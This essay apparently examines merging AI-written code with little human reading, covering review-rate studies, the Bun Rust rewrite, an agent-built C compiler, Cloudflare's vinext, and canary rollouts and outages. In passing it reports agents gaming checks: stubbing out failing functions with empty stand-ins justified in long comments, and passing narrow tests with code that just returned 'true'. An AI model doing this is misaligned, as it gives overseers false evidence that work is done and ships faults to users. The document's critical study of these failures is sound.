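*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations, most of them AI developers. About 80 percent of pull requests without traces of AI had a formal review by another person, and the rate was typically 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with such traces. That gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, so a few very active people may have produced it. Among "fleet operators" (the study's term, presumably for people who run many agents at once), the review rate fell from about 50 percent in early 2024 to under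 30 percent. In projects that stayed active throughout, it fell only to about 40 percent.

When people do review agents' code, they seem to scrutinize it. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five agents drew more comments on average than people's, although projects merged them faster. More worryingly, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that in work people did together with AI, contributors with little ownership of the code got faster approval and less scrutiny than core members. Those contributors are probably the least likely to notice what the agent has missed.

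### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double merged pull requests per person within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, pull requests per active developer had reached 2.09 times the level of early 2025, and the company labelled about 90 percent of all pull requests as AI-authored. The researchers attribute only part of the rise to AI. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied pull requests per developer by 1.46.

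Total volume grew 3.1 times but the number of reviewers only 1.5 times, and the company made up the difference mostly with automated review:

| Share of pull requests | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The merge rate fell from 91 to 85 percent, which the researchers treat as essentially flat. The share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change also fell slightly. A manager could take these figures as proof that less human review had done no harm.

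Revert rates are weak evidence of code quality, mainly because developers revert a change only when they notice a fault, trace it to that change and decide to undo it. They can also repair the fault with a new change, which agents make easier. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, faster than pull requests as a whole, but He and colleagues could not tell whether the fixes repaired old faults or new ones. Developers seldom revert code merely because it is hard to change.

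The number of reverts can also grow while the revert rate stays flat. If the shop undoes 20 of 1,000 changes one year and 40 of 2,000 the next, the rate stays at 2 percent but its customers meet twice as many faults. At the company, reverts per developer rose 1.4-fold while pull requests rose 1.8-fold. The researchers also found that AI-authored pull requests were less often reverts, but they didn't link each revert to the change it undid, so this finding doesn't show whose code was reverted.

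Still, a sudden collapse in quality would probably have shown up in these figures. He and colleagues claim only this, and say they can't rule out harm to quality.

### What developers say

A repository doesn't show whether a reviewer who approved a change without comment spent ten minutes reading it or didn't read it at all. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that repository studies offer limited insight into how individual reviewers assess AI-authored changes. Researchers can at least ask reviewers about this in surveys.

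The best-known surveys are more informative about how many developers use AI than about how they check its code. In Stack Overflow's 2026 survey, over 70 percent of developers reported using AI daily, and the 2025 DORA report from Google, which sells AI coding tools, put adoption at 90 percent (both cited by He and colleagues). Someone who uses an agent every day may read all its code or none of it, so neither figure shows how many developers ship code unread. Some may rely on tests instead. In a 2025 survey cited by Dipongkor and colleagues, developers used AI assistants to write tests but were sceptical about the tests' quality and coverage.

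If a survey asked developers whether they review AI-written code before merging it, their answers would depend on what they count as review. Willison tries out the program without reading every line, so he could reasonably answer yes or no. The company that He and colleagues studied could accurately report that people reviewed 68 percent of its pull requests, or that they wrote something about only 21 percent.

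Programmers' accounts of their own habits have also matched the records poorly in the past. The developers who claimed to use test-driven development seldom followed it, and the Microsoft programmers who said they reviewed code to find defects mostly commented on other things. Both groups made their checking sound more thorough than it was, so a survey would probably understate how much code is merged unread.

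Even perfect records of who read which changes would not show that skipping the reading caused a fault. Suppose an online shop's developers read every change to payments, where 4 percent of changes turn out to be faulty, and skip changes to the wording of pages, where 1 percent do. Unread changes would then look four times safer than read ones. Tracing a fault to an unread change would not prove that skipping the reading caused it either, because even a careful reader might have missed it. To measure the effect, a company could randomly choose which changes get a careful human reading, treat all changes the same otherwise, and compare the faults that appear over the following months.

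## Reports of whole systems accepted on their test suites

No company appears to have published an experiment like that, but several have described whole programs they accepted mainly because the tests passed. The people who write these accounts usually built the program or sell the tools behind it, so the accounts need to be read alongside what outsiders found.

### The Bun rewrite

Bun runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser, and developers download it more than 22 million times a month. Jarred Sumner wrote the first version in Zig, a language in which programmers must release memory themselves. If they forget, the program slowly uses up the computer's memory, and if they release the same memory twice, it may crash. Bun kept having both kinds of bug, and the compiler for another language, Rust, would reject many of them. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how agents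 translated Bun's 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust in 11 days in May 2026. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year.

Anthropic has owned Bun since December 2025 and employs Sumner, and the agents ran on a pre-release version of its Claude Fable 5 model. The company therefore had an interest in the rewrite going well and in people hearing about it.

The work went roughly like this, with up to 64 agents at a time:

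1. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how each pattern in the Zig code should look in Rust, and Claude wrote the answers down as a guide.
2. Agents translated three files as a trial, then all 1,448. One agent wrote each translation, two others reviewed it and a fourth applied their corrections.
3. Agents fixed about 16,000 compiler errors.
4. Agents ran Bun's test suite and fixed the failures. In CI, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23 in two days, and eventually to zero on all six platforms.
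5. Sumner confirmed that the tests were really running, tried out some commands himself and merged the change.

On Linux, the suite's 60,624 tests made 1,386,826 assertion calls. An assertion counts each time it runs, so one inside a loop may count a thousand times.

Few teams have a test suite so useful for checking a port. It existed before the port, so its expected results could not come from an agent's reading of the new code. The tests are TypeScript programs that use Bun much as its users do, so the same tests run on the Zig and Rust versions. If they had been Zig unit tests, agents would have had to translate them too, and somebody would have had to check the translation. When a test failed, an agent could look up the right behaviour in the old code.

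Sumner reports that nobody skipped or deleted a test. That doesn't rule out edited tests, and at least one test had become wrong. That test gave Bun a settings file with 25,000 levels of nesting and required an error. The Rust version used less memory per level and read the file successfully, so it failed the test.

### How much anyone read

Two other copies of Claude reviewed each change. They saw none of the author's reasoning and were told to look for reasons the code was wrong. In one case, the new code handed memory to another library to release later, but then also released it immediately. The code compiled and looked plausible, but a reviewer caught the mistake.

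When Sumner asked the agents to get every part of the program to compile, some replaced functions that had errors with empty stand-ins and wrote long comments to justify doing so. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within hours. He generally corrected the instructions in this way and left the code to the agents.

Sumner also read a lot of the code, with the Zig and Rust versions side by side, and checked whether the reviewers were catching real discrepancies. But the change added just over a million lines. At 300 lines an hour, about the fastest pace for careful reading, one person would need more than 3,300 hours to read them, so most of the code can't have had a careful human reader before the merge.

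By Sumner's count, the agents' use of the model came to about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Willison (2026) remarks that Anthropic's staff don't have to pay for it. The figure excludes work after the merge, which included 11 rounds of automated security review and round-the-clock fuzzing.

### Nineteen regressions

By July, the team knew of 19 regressions from the rewrite and had fixed them all. The whole suite had passed at the merge, so none of the 19 had made a test fail. Most came from lines that look the same in Zig and Rust but behave differently.

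One involved an assertion inside the program itself, which stops the program if something that should be true is false. Simplified, the Zig line and its translation were:

```
assert(insertStale(file) == expected_position);          // Zig
debug_assert!(insert_stale(file) == expected_position);  // Rust
```

The line adds a file to a list and checks that it is in the expected position. In Zig, `assert` is an ordinary function, so the program always adds the file before checking its position. Rust's `debug_assert!` works the same way in debug builds, which programmers use while developing. In release builds, which users get, the compiler saves time by removing the whole line, including the part that adds the file.

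The list tracks files for hot reloading, a feature that updates a web page whenever its programmer saves a change. In the release version, hot reloading broke for some projects that use React. Tests on a debug build could not have found the fault, and tests on a release build would have found it only if they covered this combination of features. A reader who knew both languages well might have caught it, and so might a simple automated rule against changing anything inside `debug_assert!`.

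A second regression was easier to spot in the code. Bun stores long filenames in blocks, and the translation set the block size to 64 instead of 2,048. This cut the number of filenames Bun could hold from 8.4 million to 270,272, which some real projects exceed, although no test did. A comment above the number marked it as a placeholder until a later phase of the work, so anyone who read it would have known that the job wasn't finished.

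Sumner compares the 19 regressions with 128 bugs in the last Zig version that the new version fixes. These range from help text in the wrong colour to serious memory leaks. In one test that built the same project 2,000 times, the old version ended up using 6.7 GB of memory and the new one 0.6 GB. The two counts aren't directly comparable, because the bugs differ in severity and the regressions are only those that somebody had noticed while most users still had the Zig version. The 128 also include leaks that the team found by improving its leak detection, so the translation isn't responsible for all the fixes. But the Zig version presumably passed the suite with most of these bugs in it, so the tests had been missing faults in human-written code as well.

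### Outside reports on Bun

Prisma, which makes database software, ran the most useful independent test. A script that leaked memory on the old version used more than 900 MiB after about 96 rounds, but on the Rust version it peaked at about 118 MiB over 4,096 rounds. Database connections that used to lock up after a server was paused now recovered. Prisma was only checking whether these two faults were gone, not looking for new ones.

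Claude Code has run on the Rust version of Bun since 17 June, and Sumner says barely anyone noticed. Version 1.4, the first stable release in Rust, came out on 20 August after about three months as a preview build. According to the announcement (Bun, 2026), it passes 3,743 test files from the suite of Node.js, an older program that does a similar job, and since version 1.3 the team has added 1,517 tests from that suite to those that run on every change. These tests are a partly independent check because other people wrote them for another program. Nobody outside the company seems to have counted the regressions since July.

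### A C compiler checked against GCC

Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes a compiler that agents wrote from scratch, whereas Bun's agents had an old version of the same program to copy. In early 2026, 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 produced the 100,000-line compiler in two weeks for just under $20,000. Carlini, who works at Anthropic and was one of the researchers behind ImpossibleBench, wrote little about how the compiler should work and put most of his effort into the tests.

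The agents first worked through test suites that people had written for other compilers, and the finished compiler passes 99 percent of most of them. They then tried to compile real programs, including the Linux kernel. The kernel is effectively one enormous test, so all 16 agents got stuck on the same bug. Carlini used the established compiler GCC as a reference. A script compiled a random majority of the kernel's files with GCC and the rest with the new compiler. If the kernel failed to run, the fault was in the files the new compiler had compiled, and the script could narrow it down further. Each agent could now look for a different bug, and the new compiler eventually built a version of Linux that starts on three kinds of processor.

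Regehr (2026) leads the research group that developed Csmith, the random program generator that Yang and colleagues used to find hundreds of compiler bugs. Someone had already run the new compiler, which scored 99 percent on most test suites, on 101 programs from Csmith and 101 from another generator, YARPGen. It silently produced wrong code for 14 of the Csmith programs and five of the YARPGen programs.

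Regehr then used YARPGen to find faults, shortened each failing program to a few lines and gave it to OpenAI's Codex to fix the fault. One fault involved storing numbers in fewer bytes. For example, cutting 256 down to a single byte leaves 0, which C treats as false, but the compiler could still treat the number as 256 and choose the wrong branch. Regehr says such mistakes are typical of someone who hasn't read the C standard carefully.

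After 11 repairs, about 200,000 new programs from YARPGen and about 200,000 from Csmith revealed no more wrong code. By the 3/n rule, the failure rate on programs like these is below about 0.0015 percent. Regehr still expects faults in the parts of C that neither generator uses. He doesn't know whether the repairs are good beyond the fact that they work, and says he doesn't care to understand the code. This is perhaps the clearest example of successful repair without a human reader, but it depended on two generators and two trusted compilers that took experts many years to build.

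The code was harder to extend than to repair, and near the end of the project new features frequently broke old ones. Carlini added CI to prevent this, but there were some limitations he could not fix. The compiler relies on GCC for one early stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs, and the programs it compiles run more slowly than those GCC compiles with all optimisation switched off. Chris Lattner, who created the Clang compiler, did read the code, and Willison quotes his verdict that it resembles "a competent textbook implementation". Carlini, who used to break into companies' products to test their security, is uneasy about programmers releasing software they have never personally verified.

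### A copy of Next.js

Next.js is a popular framework from Vercel for building websites. In *How we rebuilt Next.js with AI in one week*, Faulkner describes how he and Claude wrote a replacement, vinext, for his employer, Cloudflare. It cost about $1,100.

Faulkner defined each task, let the agent write both the code and the tests, and merged the change if the tests passed. Other agents reviewed the pull requests. The suite grew to more than 1,700 smaller tests and 380 that operate a web browser, some of which came directly from the Next.js project. The new framework covered 94 percent of the functions Next.js offers programmers. Faulkner chose the design himself and regularly had to correct the agent when its code seemed right but didn't match what Next.js does.

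Cloudflare called the result experimental but said customers were already using it in production. InfoQ's *Cloudflare Releases Experimental Next.js Alternative Built with AI Assistance* (2026) warns that it is experimental in the opening paragraph, while The Pragmatic Engineer's *Cloudflare rewrites Next.js as AI rewrites commercial open source* criticizes Cloudflare's announcement for not mentioning this until midway through.

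Security researchers soon found serious faults. Pedhapati and Jaiswal, in *Vibe-Hacking Cloudflare’s vinext*, had their company's AI tool examine the framework overnight. It reported 45 problems, and they confirmed 24 by hand, four of them critical. Three of the faults show different ways for a large suite to miss something:

- When several people used a site at once, one user's request could pick up another user's login. The tests sent only one request at a time.
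- The framework could store one user's private page and show it to everybody. Next.js avoids this with a rule that developed out of production incidents and appears in neither its documentation nor its tests.
- Two parts of the framework could interpret the same web address differently, so a visitor could get past a login check. Each part worked correctly on its own.

Pedhapati and Jaiswal sell this kind of scan, and Vercel competes with Cloudflare, so both had a motive to report faults. Two of Pedhapati and Jaiswal's 24 findings are of negligible severity, and several share a cause. Vercel's chief executive, @rauchg, announced seven vulnerabilities, two of them critical, but some of the seven were already among the 24. Cloudflare repaired the faults, however, which suggests that they were real.

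The storage fault is the most instructive. Faulkner had a reference program, but he used its tests and documentation, which left out a rule that the program followed. Sending requests from two logged-in users to both frameworks and comparing the replies would have exposed the difference. The fault also matters more than a wrong delivery fee, because a web shop built on this framework could show one customer's orders to another even if the shop's own code had no mistakes.

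A separate implementation can also avoid the original's faults. When researchers disclosed vulnerabilities in Next.js and React in May 2026, Cloudflare's *WAF and framework adapter mitigations for React and Next.js vulnerabilities* (2026) reported that the latest version of vinext had none of them.

### StrongDM's hidden scenarios

StrongDM's software controls who can use each of a company's online services, so a fault could give access to the wrong person. Its three-person AI team still keeps people away from the code. Early on, an agent passed some narrow tests with code that just returned "true", and McCarthy concluded that tests were not enough.

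The team replaced them with scenarios, which are descriptions of a customer using the software from start to finish. It often stores them outside the project, where the coding agents can't see them, so they work like held-out tests. Other agents act out the scenarios many times, and a model judges each attempt:

satisfaction = attempts that would probably satisfy the user / all attempts

Trying this on real services would be slow and sometimes dangerous, so agents also built copies of six of them, including Slack, Jira and Google Drive. The team can run thousands of scenarios an hour on these copies. Willison (2026), in *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*, explains that the agents worked from each service's public documentation and had to make the copies work with the client libraries programmers already use to connect to the real service. That is a good independent check, but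 a copy could still lack an unwritten rule like the one in Next.js if the libraries don't depend on it.

Running the scenarios has a similar weakness, because more attempts don't correct a judging model that is wrong about what a customer needs. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) objects that the model that writes the code and the model that judges it may miss the same errors. It also asks who would be liable if an error nobody had seen let an intruder in. Software contracts usually disclaim most liability, and the article argues that companies have kept the same wording even for code that nobody has looked at.

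McCarthy publishes no satisfaction scores or fault counts, so the process is best treated as a proposal. It is also expensive, since he suggests that each engineer should spend at least $1,000 a day on models. Willison says the approach would interest him far less if it really cost an extra $20,000 a month per engineer.

### Conditions these cases share

| Program | Who wrote the tests | Reference program | Who bears the cost of a fault |
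|---|---|---|---|
| Bun | Bun's developers, before the port | The Zig version | Bun's users, including Anthropic |
| C compiler | Mostly developers of other compilers | GCC | Almost nobody, as it is a research project |
| vinext | Partly the Next.js developers, partly the agent | Next.js | Website owners and their visitors |
| StrongDM | Apparently models, with people choosing the scenarios | None for the product, only copies of connected services | Customers who rely on it for security |

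In the three cases with published results, agents reproduced existing programs. People had already decided what each program should do, and tests that predated the project recorded many of those decisions. Faulkner says the work would have gone much less well without Next.js's documentation and tests. Gergely, in *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, names similar conditions for repeating the Bun rewrite: an extremely robust test suite, a motivated engineer who knows the code very well, and a willingness to spend a lot on models without knowing how well it will work.

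Most everyday programming lacks these conditions. For example, no earlier program or test could determine what the web shop should charge islanders for large orders. The four cases are therefore fairly good evidence for accepting a port or a replacement with little reading of the code, but hardly any evidence for accepting a new feature that way. Only StrongDM is building a new product, and it has published no results.

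They also give little evidence about what happens when nobody understands a program. Sumner had written the original Bun, and the translation kept its structure so that the team would still recognise it. In Naur's terms, the people who had the theory of the old program could mostly apply it to the new one.

The person who accepts the code is often not the one harmed by its faults. Anthropic had a strong reason to be careful with Bun because its own product runs on it. Visitors to a website can't choose its framework or tell whether anyone has read the code, even though its faults can leak their data.

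Finally, companies publish failures less often than successes. Anderson (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s Bun Rust rewrite merged at speed of AI* that only days before the merge, Sumner had said there was a very high chance of throwing all the code away. If he had thrown it away, there would probably have been no long article with charts of every commit. Carlini mentions that earlier models could not produce a compiler that could handle large projects, and Faulkner mentions that Cloudflare had failed once before to rebuild Next.js, but both were announcing a later success. These reports show that agents can produce large working systems this way, but not how many attempts ended with a program that passed its tests but was unusable.

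## Staged rollout and telemetry: evidence from production

All 19 of Bun's known regressions got past a test suite that makes more than a million assertion calls. Companies that run large online services expect some faults to get past their tests, so they release a new version to a small share of users first, compare its behaviour with the old version's, and withdraw it if it does worse. This can stop a fault before it reaches everyone, even if nobody has read the code.

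### From one percent to everyone

Google's *Canarying Releases* defines canarying as a partial, time-limited deployment of a change, followed by an evaluation that helps decide whether to continue. The part of the service that receives the change is the canary, and the rest is the control.

Suppose the web shop's agent has written a new delivery function, with fees that depend on the country. The team puts it behind a feature flag, a setting that turns a piece of code on or off while the program is running:

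```
if flag_is_on("fees_by_country", customer):
    fee = new_delivery_fee(weight, order, country)
else:
    fee = delivery_fee(weight, order)
```

The release could then go like this:

1. The team installs the new version on a few servers that handle 1 percent of requests. The flag is off, so customers should notice no change.
2. All servers send back telemetry, which means measurements such as error counts and response times. A program compares the canary's figures with the control's over the same hours, so that a busy evening or a failure at the card company affects both groups.
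3. If the canary does clearly worse, the program sends its traffic back to the old version. This is a rollback.
4. If it does no worse, the new version goes to 10 percent of the servers, then to half, then to all of them, with a new comparison each time.
5. The team turns on the flag for 1 percent of customers and widens it in the same way. If the new fees cause trouble, turning the flag off restores the old ones without installing anything.
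6. After some weeks without trouble, the agent deletes the old function and the flag.

*Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) describes a shared service at Google that compares servers that have received a change with servers that have not. Many teams use the service, and it often configures itself. Depending on the result, the release process may continue, roll back or alert a person.

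Waze, a navigation app owned by Google, estimated that canary releases can prevent a quarter of all incidents on its services, including most of those that users notice. Google Cloud reported the figure while promoting a canary tool that Google helped develop, so it is only a rough guide. More recently, Dauginis and Chen reported in *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding* that CloudKitchens puts over 80 percent of its service releases through a canary. They think careful human inspection has so far kept AI-written code from lowering quality, and they recommend canaries in case that changes.

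The best published results come from Microsoft. *Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that monitors updates to the company's Azure cloud. Many updates are under way at once, so when servers start to fail, the system must first identify which update is responsible. It ranks the updates by how closely the failures match each installation in place and time, then stops the most likely one if the damage is serious enough. For updates to the software that runs customers' workloads, 92.4 percent of its alarms were correct, and it missed no bad updates. For updates to the software that manages those workloads, 94.9 percent of its alarms were correct, and it caught 99.8 percent of the bad updates.

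Researchers can count an update that Gandalf missed only if somebody eventually discovers that it was bad. An update that calculated something wrong would not lower Gandalf's score if it disturbed none of the signals that Gandalf monitors and nobody noticed the error. Gandalf's apparently large advantage over Basili and Selby's careful readers, who found only about half the faults in short programs, may therefore be partly due to uncounted misses.

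### How many requests it takes

Suppose the new version crashes on one request in 10,000. The probability that the canary meets the fault at least once in n requests is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^n

By the same arithmetic as the 3/n bound, a fault that affects one request in 10,000 has a 63 percent chance of appearing at least once in 10,000 requests and a 95 percent chance in 30,000. Keleher, in *You're already running canary servers*, recommends requiring 50,000 successful requests without a single server error. A fault this rare would pass that test less than 1 percent of the time.

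A large service can handle 30,000 requests in minutes. A shop with 10,000 orders a day would need 300 days to reach that number with a canary that receives 1 percent of orders. Sending half its orders to the new version would cut the time to six days, but would expose half its customers to any fault. Small teams therefore get much less protection from a canary than the companies that popularized the method.

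Meeting the fault is also different from noticing it. Real services always produce some errors, for example when a customer loses the connection. If the error rate is a in the control and b in the canary, and the two groups are the same size, each needs roughly

n ≈ 6.2 × (a + b) / (b − a)²

requests. This gives an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference and a 5 percent chance of a false alarm when there is none. If the old version fails on 10 requests in 10,000 and the new one on 11, each group needs about 1.3 million requests.

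Watching more measurements helps only up to a point. If a program compares 20 unrelated measurements, each with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, it will wrongly flag 64 percent of good releases. Keleher has found many measurements too noisy for strict limits and suggests a few loose ones, such as stopping a release that uses twice the processor time, though loose limits miss smaller problems.

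If the new function charges 9 for a 2 kg parcel instead of 5 without raising an error, the customer pays, the order goes through, and error counts and response times stay normal, even after a million orders. The shop could also monitor the average delivery fee, which would soon expose a function that always returned 0. But if one order in 200 is a small order with a parcel of exactly 2 kg, the overcharge raises the average by only 0.02. The average is also supposed to change when the shop introduces new fees, so somebody has to know by how much. Like a regression test, a canary uses the old version as its test oracle, so it doesn't distinguish a mistake from an intended change.

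### Faults that raise no alarm

Several other kinds of fault can also pass through a staged rollout:

- **Rare load patterns.** If the checkout locks up only when thousands of people order at the same moment, a canary in a quiet week will look healthy.
- **Slow leaks.** A server with 8 GB of memory to spare that loses 1 MB a minute runs for more than five days before it fails. A canary that lasts an hour will pass unless somebody watches the trend in memory use.
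- **Security holes.** The login faults in vinext needed a particular kind of request, and a successful intruder's request can look like any other successful request.
- **Changes that nobody can undo.** If the new version deletes customers' old addresses, a rollback restores the program without the addresses. The canary limits the loss to a few customers, provided that someone notices before the next stage.

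Teams can reduce some of these risks with longer canaries, simulated load and backups, but these take time or money, and the team has to anticipate the danger.

### Changes that reached everyone at once

A staged rollout protects only against changes that go through it. On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike, whose security software runs deep inside Windows, sent out, without a staged rollout, a small file describing new attack patterns. Some 8.5 million computers crashed, by Microsoft's estimate. According to CrowdStrike's root cause analysis, one kind of pattern had 21 fields, but the program supplied only 20 values to compare with them. Tests and earlier files had accepted anything in the 21st field, so the program had never needed the missing value. The July file required a particular value there, so the program read past the end of its list and crashed Windows.

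CrowdStrike released new versions of the program in stages but sent these files to customers all at once so that it could respond quickly to new attacks. Trying the file on a few hundred computers first would almost certainly have exposed the crash. The company withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many machines could no longer start properly, and people had to repair them by hand.

The faulty code behind Google Cloud's failure of 12 June 2025 had gone through a staged rollout. In May, Google added a new check to the program that authorises requests to its cloud services, and released it region by region. According to Google's incident report, the new code ran only when a certain kind of policy existed, and none did during the rollout. The rollout therefore provided no evidence about that code, just as a test suite provides none about lines it doesn't run. In June, a policy with blank fields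 entered the system. Google's databases copied it around the world within seconds, and the program crashed in region after region because the new code could not handle the blanks. The report says that a feature flag would have let Google catch the fault in staging.

The rollout system can also fail. ZDNet's *Microsoft's Azure AD authentication outage* describes a September 2020 update that Microsoft meant to install only on internal test machines. A defect in the deployment system sent it to every group of servers at once. Automatic rollback then failed because the system's records were corrupt, so engineers had to bypass it. During the incident, only 17 percent of sign-ins in the Americas succeeded, according to MSPoweruser's *Microsoft posts root cause analysis* (2020). In October 2025, a bad configuration change spread through Azure's content delivery network because a bug had disabled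 the protection against such changes. IT Pro's *The Microsoft Azure outage explained* reports that the outage lasted eight hours and that Microsoft recovered by returning to the last good configuration.

The CrowdStrike and Google incidents support testing every kind of change in stages, including data and settings, more than they support relying on reviewers. Someone reading the code might have caught the faults, since CrowdStrike's mismatch between 21 fields and 20 values and Google's missing check for blanks were both visible in it. But both companies presumably did ordinary code review, and the faults still got through.

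### A fault that waited three months

On 12 November 2026, Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service, became unavailable to most of its users for almost 24 hours. The cause was a fix that had been running since July on the gateway servers, which receive users' connections and pass them on. iTnews' *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage* reports that the fix had run worldwide for more than three months without problems. Under heavy load, the fix made many tasks queue for a shared resource until the server stopped responding. Microsoft's load tests had concentrated on weaker machines, but the queues were worse on newer machines with more processor cores.

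In its post-incident report of 20 November, Microsoft (2026) lists three conditions that together triggered the defect: planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from Teams had moved to the same gateways, and North American demand was at its peak. It adds that the combination was within normal operating limits and would have caused no disruption without the defect. An even longer canary might therefore have passed unless it coincided with all three conditions.

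The safety mechanisms then made things worse. When a server fails, Microsoft's traffic system sends its users to healthy ones, which normally keeps the service running. But if ten servers are each at 80 percent of capacity and two fail, the other eight have to run at 100 percent. Rediff's *Why Microsoft took so long to recover from massive outage* quotes Microsoft executive Charles Lamanna calling this a "cascading failure from server to server". A separate fault kept the barriers between parts of the gateway from containing it, as they should have. At the worst point, more than 80 percent of the North American servers were unresponsive, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Issues 'Code Red' After Historic Outlook and Teams Outage*.

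### Whether AI was involved

Microsoft's statement of 13 November, reproduced in NDTV Profit's *'Recovery Is Underway'* (2026), called the outage "a technical issue not related to cyber or AI / agents" and blamed an earlier network capacity upgrade. Within days Microsoft blamed the July fix instead, but it did not withdraw its denial that AI was involved. El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026) reports that the final report also ruled out the use of AI tools. Microsoft sells AI coding tools and so has an interest in denying their involvement, but the incident shows the limits of rollout and load testing whoever wrote the fix.

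Amazon's case is less clear. In March 2026, the Financial Times reported an internal briefing that linked a series of incidents to AI-assisted changes, and a rule requiring senior engineers to approve such changes. Amazon replied that only one incident had involved AI and that none had involved AI-written code. The two accounts may be partly compatible, because "AI-assisted" can also describe an engineer who follows bad advice from a tool. Outsiders can't tell how many of the incidents AI caused without the underlying reports, so the case shouldn't be used as evidence that unread code brought down Amazon's services. The approval rule wouldn't settle the matter either, since a senior engineer can approve a change without reading it closely.

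### When users are the test

A canary can greatly reduce the number of people a fault harms. If a shop takes 10,000 orders a day and a new version loses 5 percent of them, a 1 percent canary loses about five orders a day, compared with 500 after a full release. Because those customers did not volunteer, it seems fairer to start with the company's own staff or with people who have chosen a preview version, as Bun did and some other companies do, though such users may behave differently from everyone else.

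The arrangement works best when a fault does little harm and appears quickly. A customer who sees an error page can try again, but one who pays a wrong fee may never know. Patients have no say in which email service a hospital uses, yet the November outage disrupted hundreds of NHS hospitals, surgeries and community services in Britain, and some operations were cancelled, according to IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026). The article also cites an Anderson Economic Group estimate that the outage cost about $7 billion. That figure comes from one outside firm and is probably very uncertain, but whatever the total, most of it fell on people who had no part in deciding how to test the July fix.

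Like visitors to a site built on vinext, these people usually can't tell whether anyone has read the code. Telemetry may be enough to check a change to a button's colour, but they might prefer that someone had read the code that handles payments or medical records.

Waiting longer at each stage reveals more faults but delays repairs. Business Today's *Microsoft sets 1 hour recovery goal after historic outage* reports that one of Microsoft's earlier production fixes took five to six days to reach all its servers. The company now wants urgent security fixes to reach all of them safely within an hour. An hour leaves little time for a resource leak or a rare load pattern to appear, so these fixes will depend more on the checks done before rollout.

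### Repair after the alarm

Rollback is attractive because it requires no understanding: if errors rise ten minutes after a release, a program can restore the old version before anyone finds the cause. Agents make this harder by producing more changes. Suppose the shop merges 20 changes a day and releases them together, and each has a 2 percent chance of containing a fault that the telemetry can detect. About a third of the releases will contain at least one such fault. If one change is faulty, a rollback also removes the other 19, and a person or an agent still has to find the faulty one. The shop could release each change separately, but it doesn't get enough orders to test 20 canaries a day.

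Rollback also fails when the fault is old. In November, Microsoft's usual rollback methods, including feature flags, could not quickly reverse a change made in July. Engineers first had to find the cause, and El Cronista's timeline shows that they needed three hours to establish that the problem was the number of unavailable servers, not a surge in traffic. Fifteen hours passed before a repair had reversed the faulty change on even part of the capacity. Each server had to be taken out of service, restarted, patched, restarted again and returned to service, and waiting traffic at first overwhelmed the servers that came back.

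Memos seen by Reuters describe a difficult diagnosis. IBTimes UK reports that engineers exchanged more than 11,000 messages in 11 chats, while the data they needed was scattered across several tracking systems. One executive called it a "fog of war". Lamanna said the component had a history of roughly ten years of acceptable failures, which may have made its weaknesses easy to tolerate. By contrast, Google's engineers found the cause of the 2025 failure within ten minutes and had turned off the faulty code within 40, although recovery took longer in one large region. They were probably faster partly because the policy that triggered the crash was only minutes old.

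Microsoft now plans to have AI agents help engineers analyse data about the health of its systems. Agents may be as useful for this as for ordinary changes, but in an outage, acting on a wrong explanation can make things worse. If the shop's checkout fails and an agent blames the new delivery function, engineers can easily test this by turning off the flag. But if it proposes restarting every server at once, somebody has to know whether the waiting customers will overwhelm them again.
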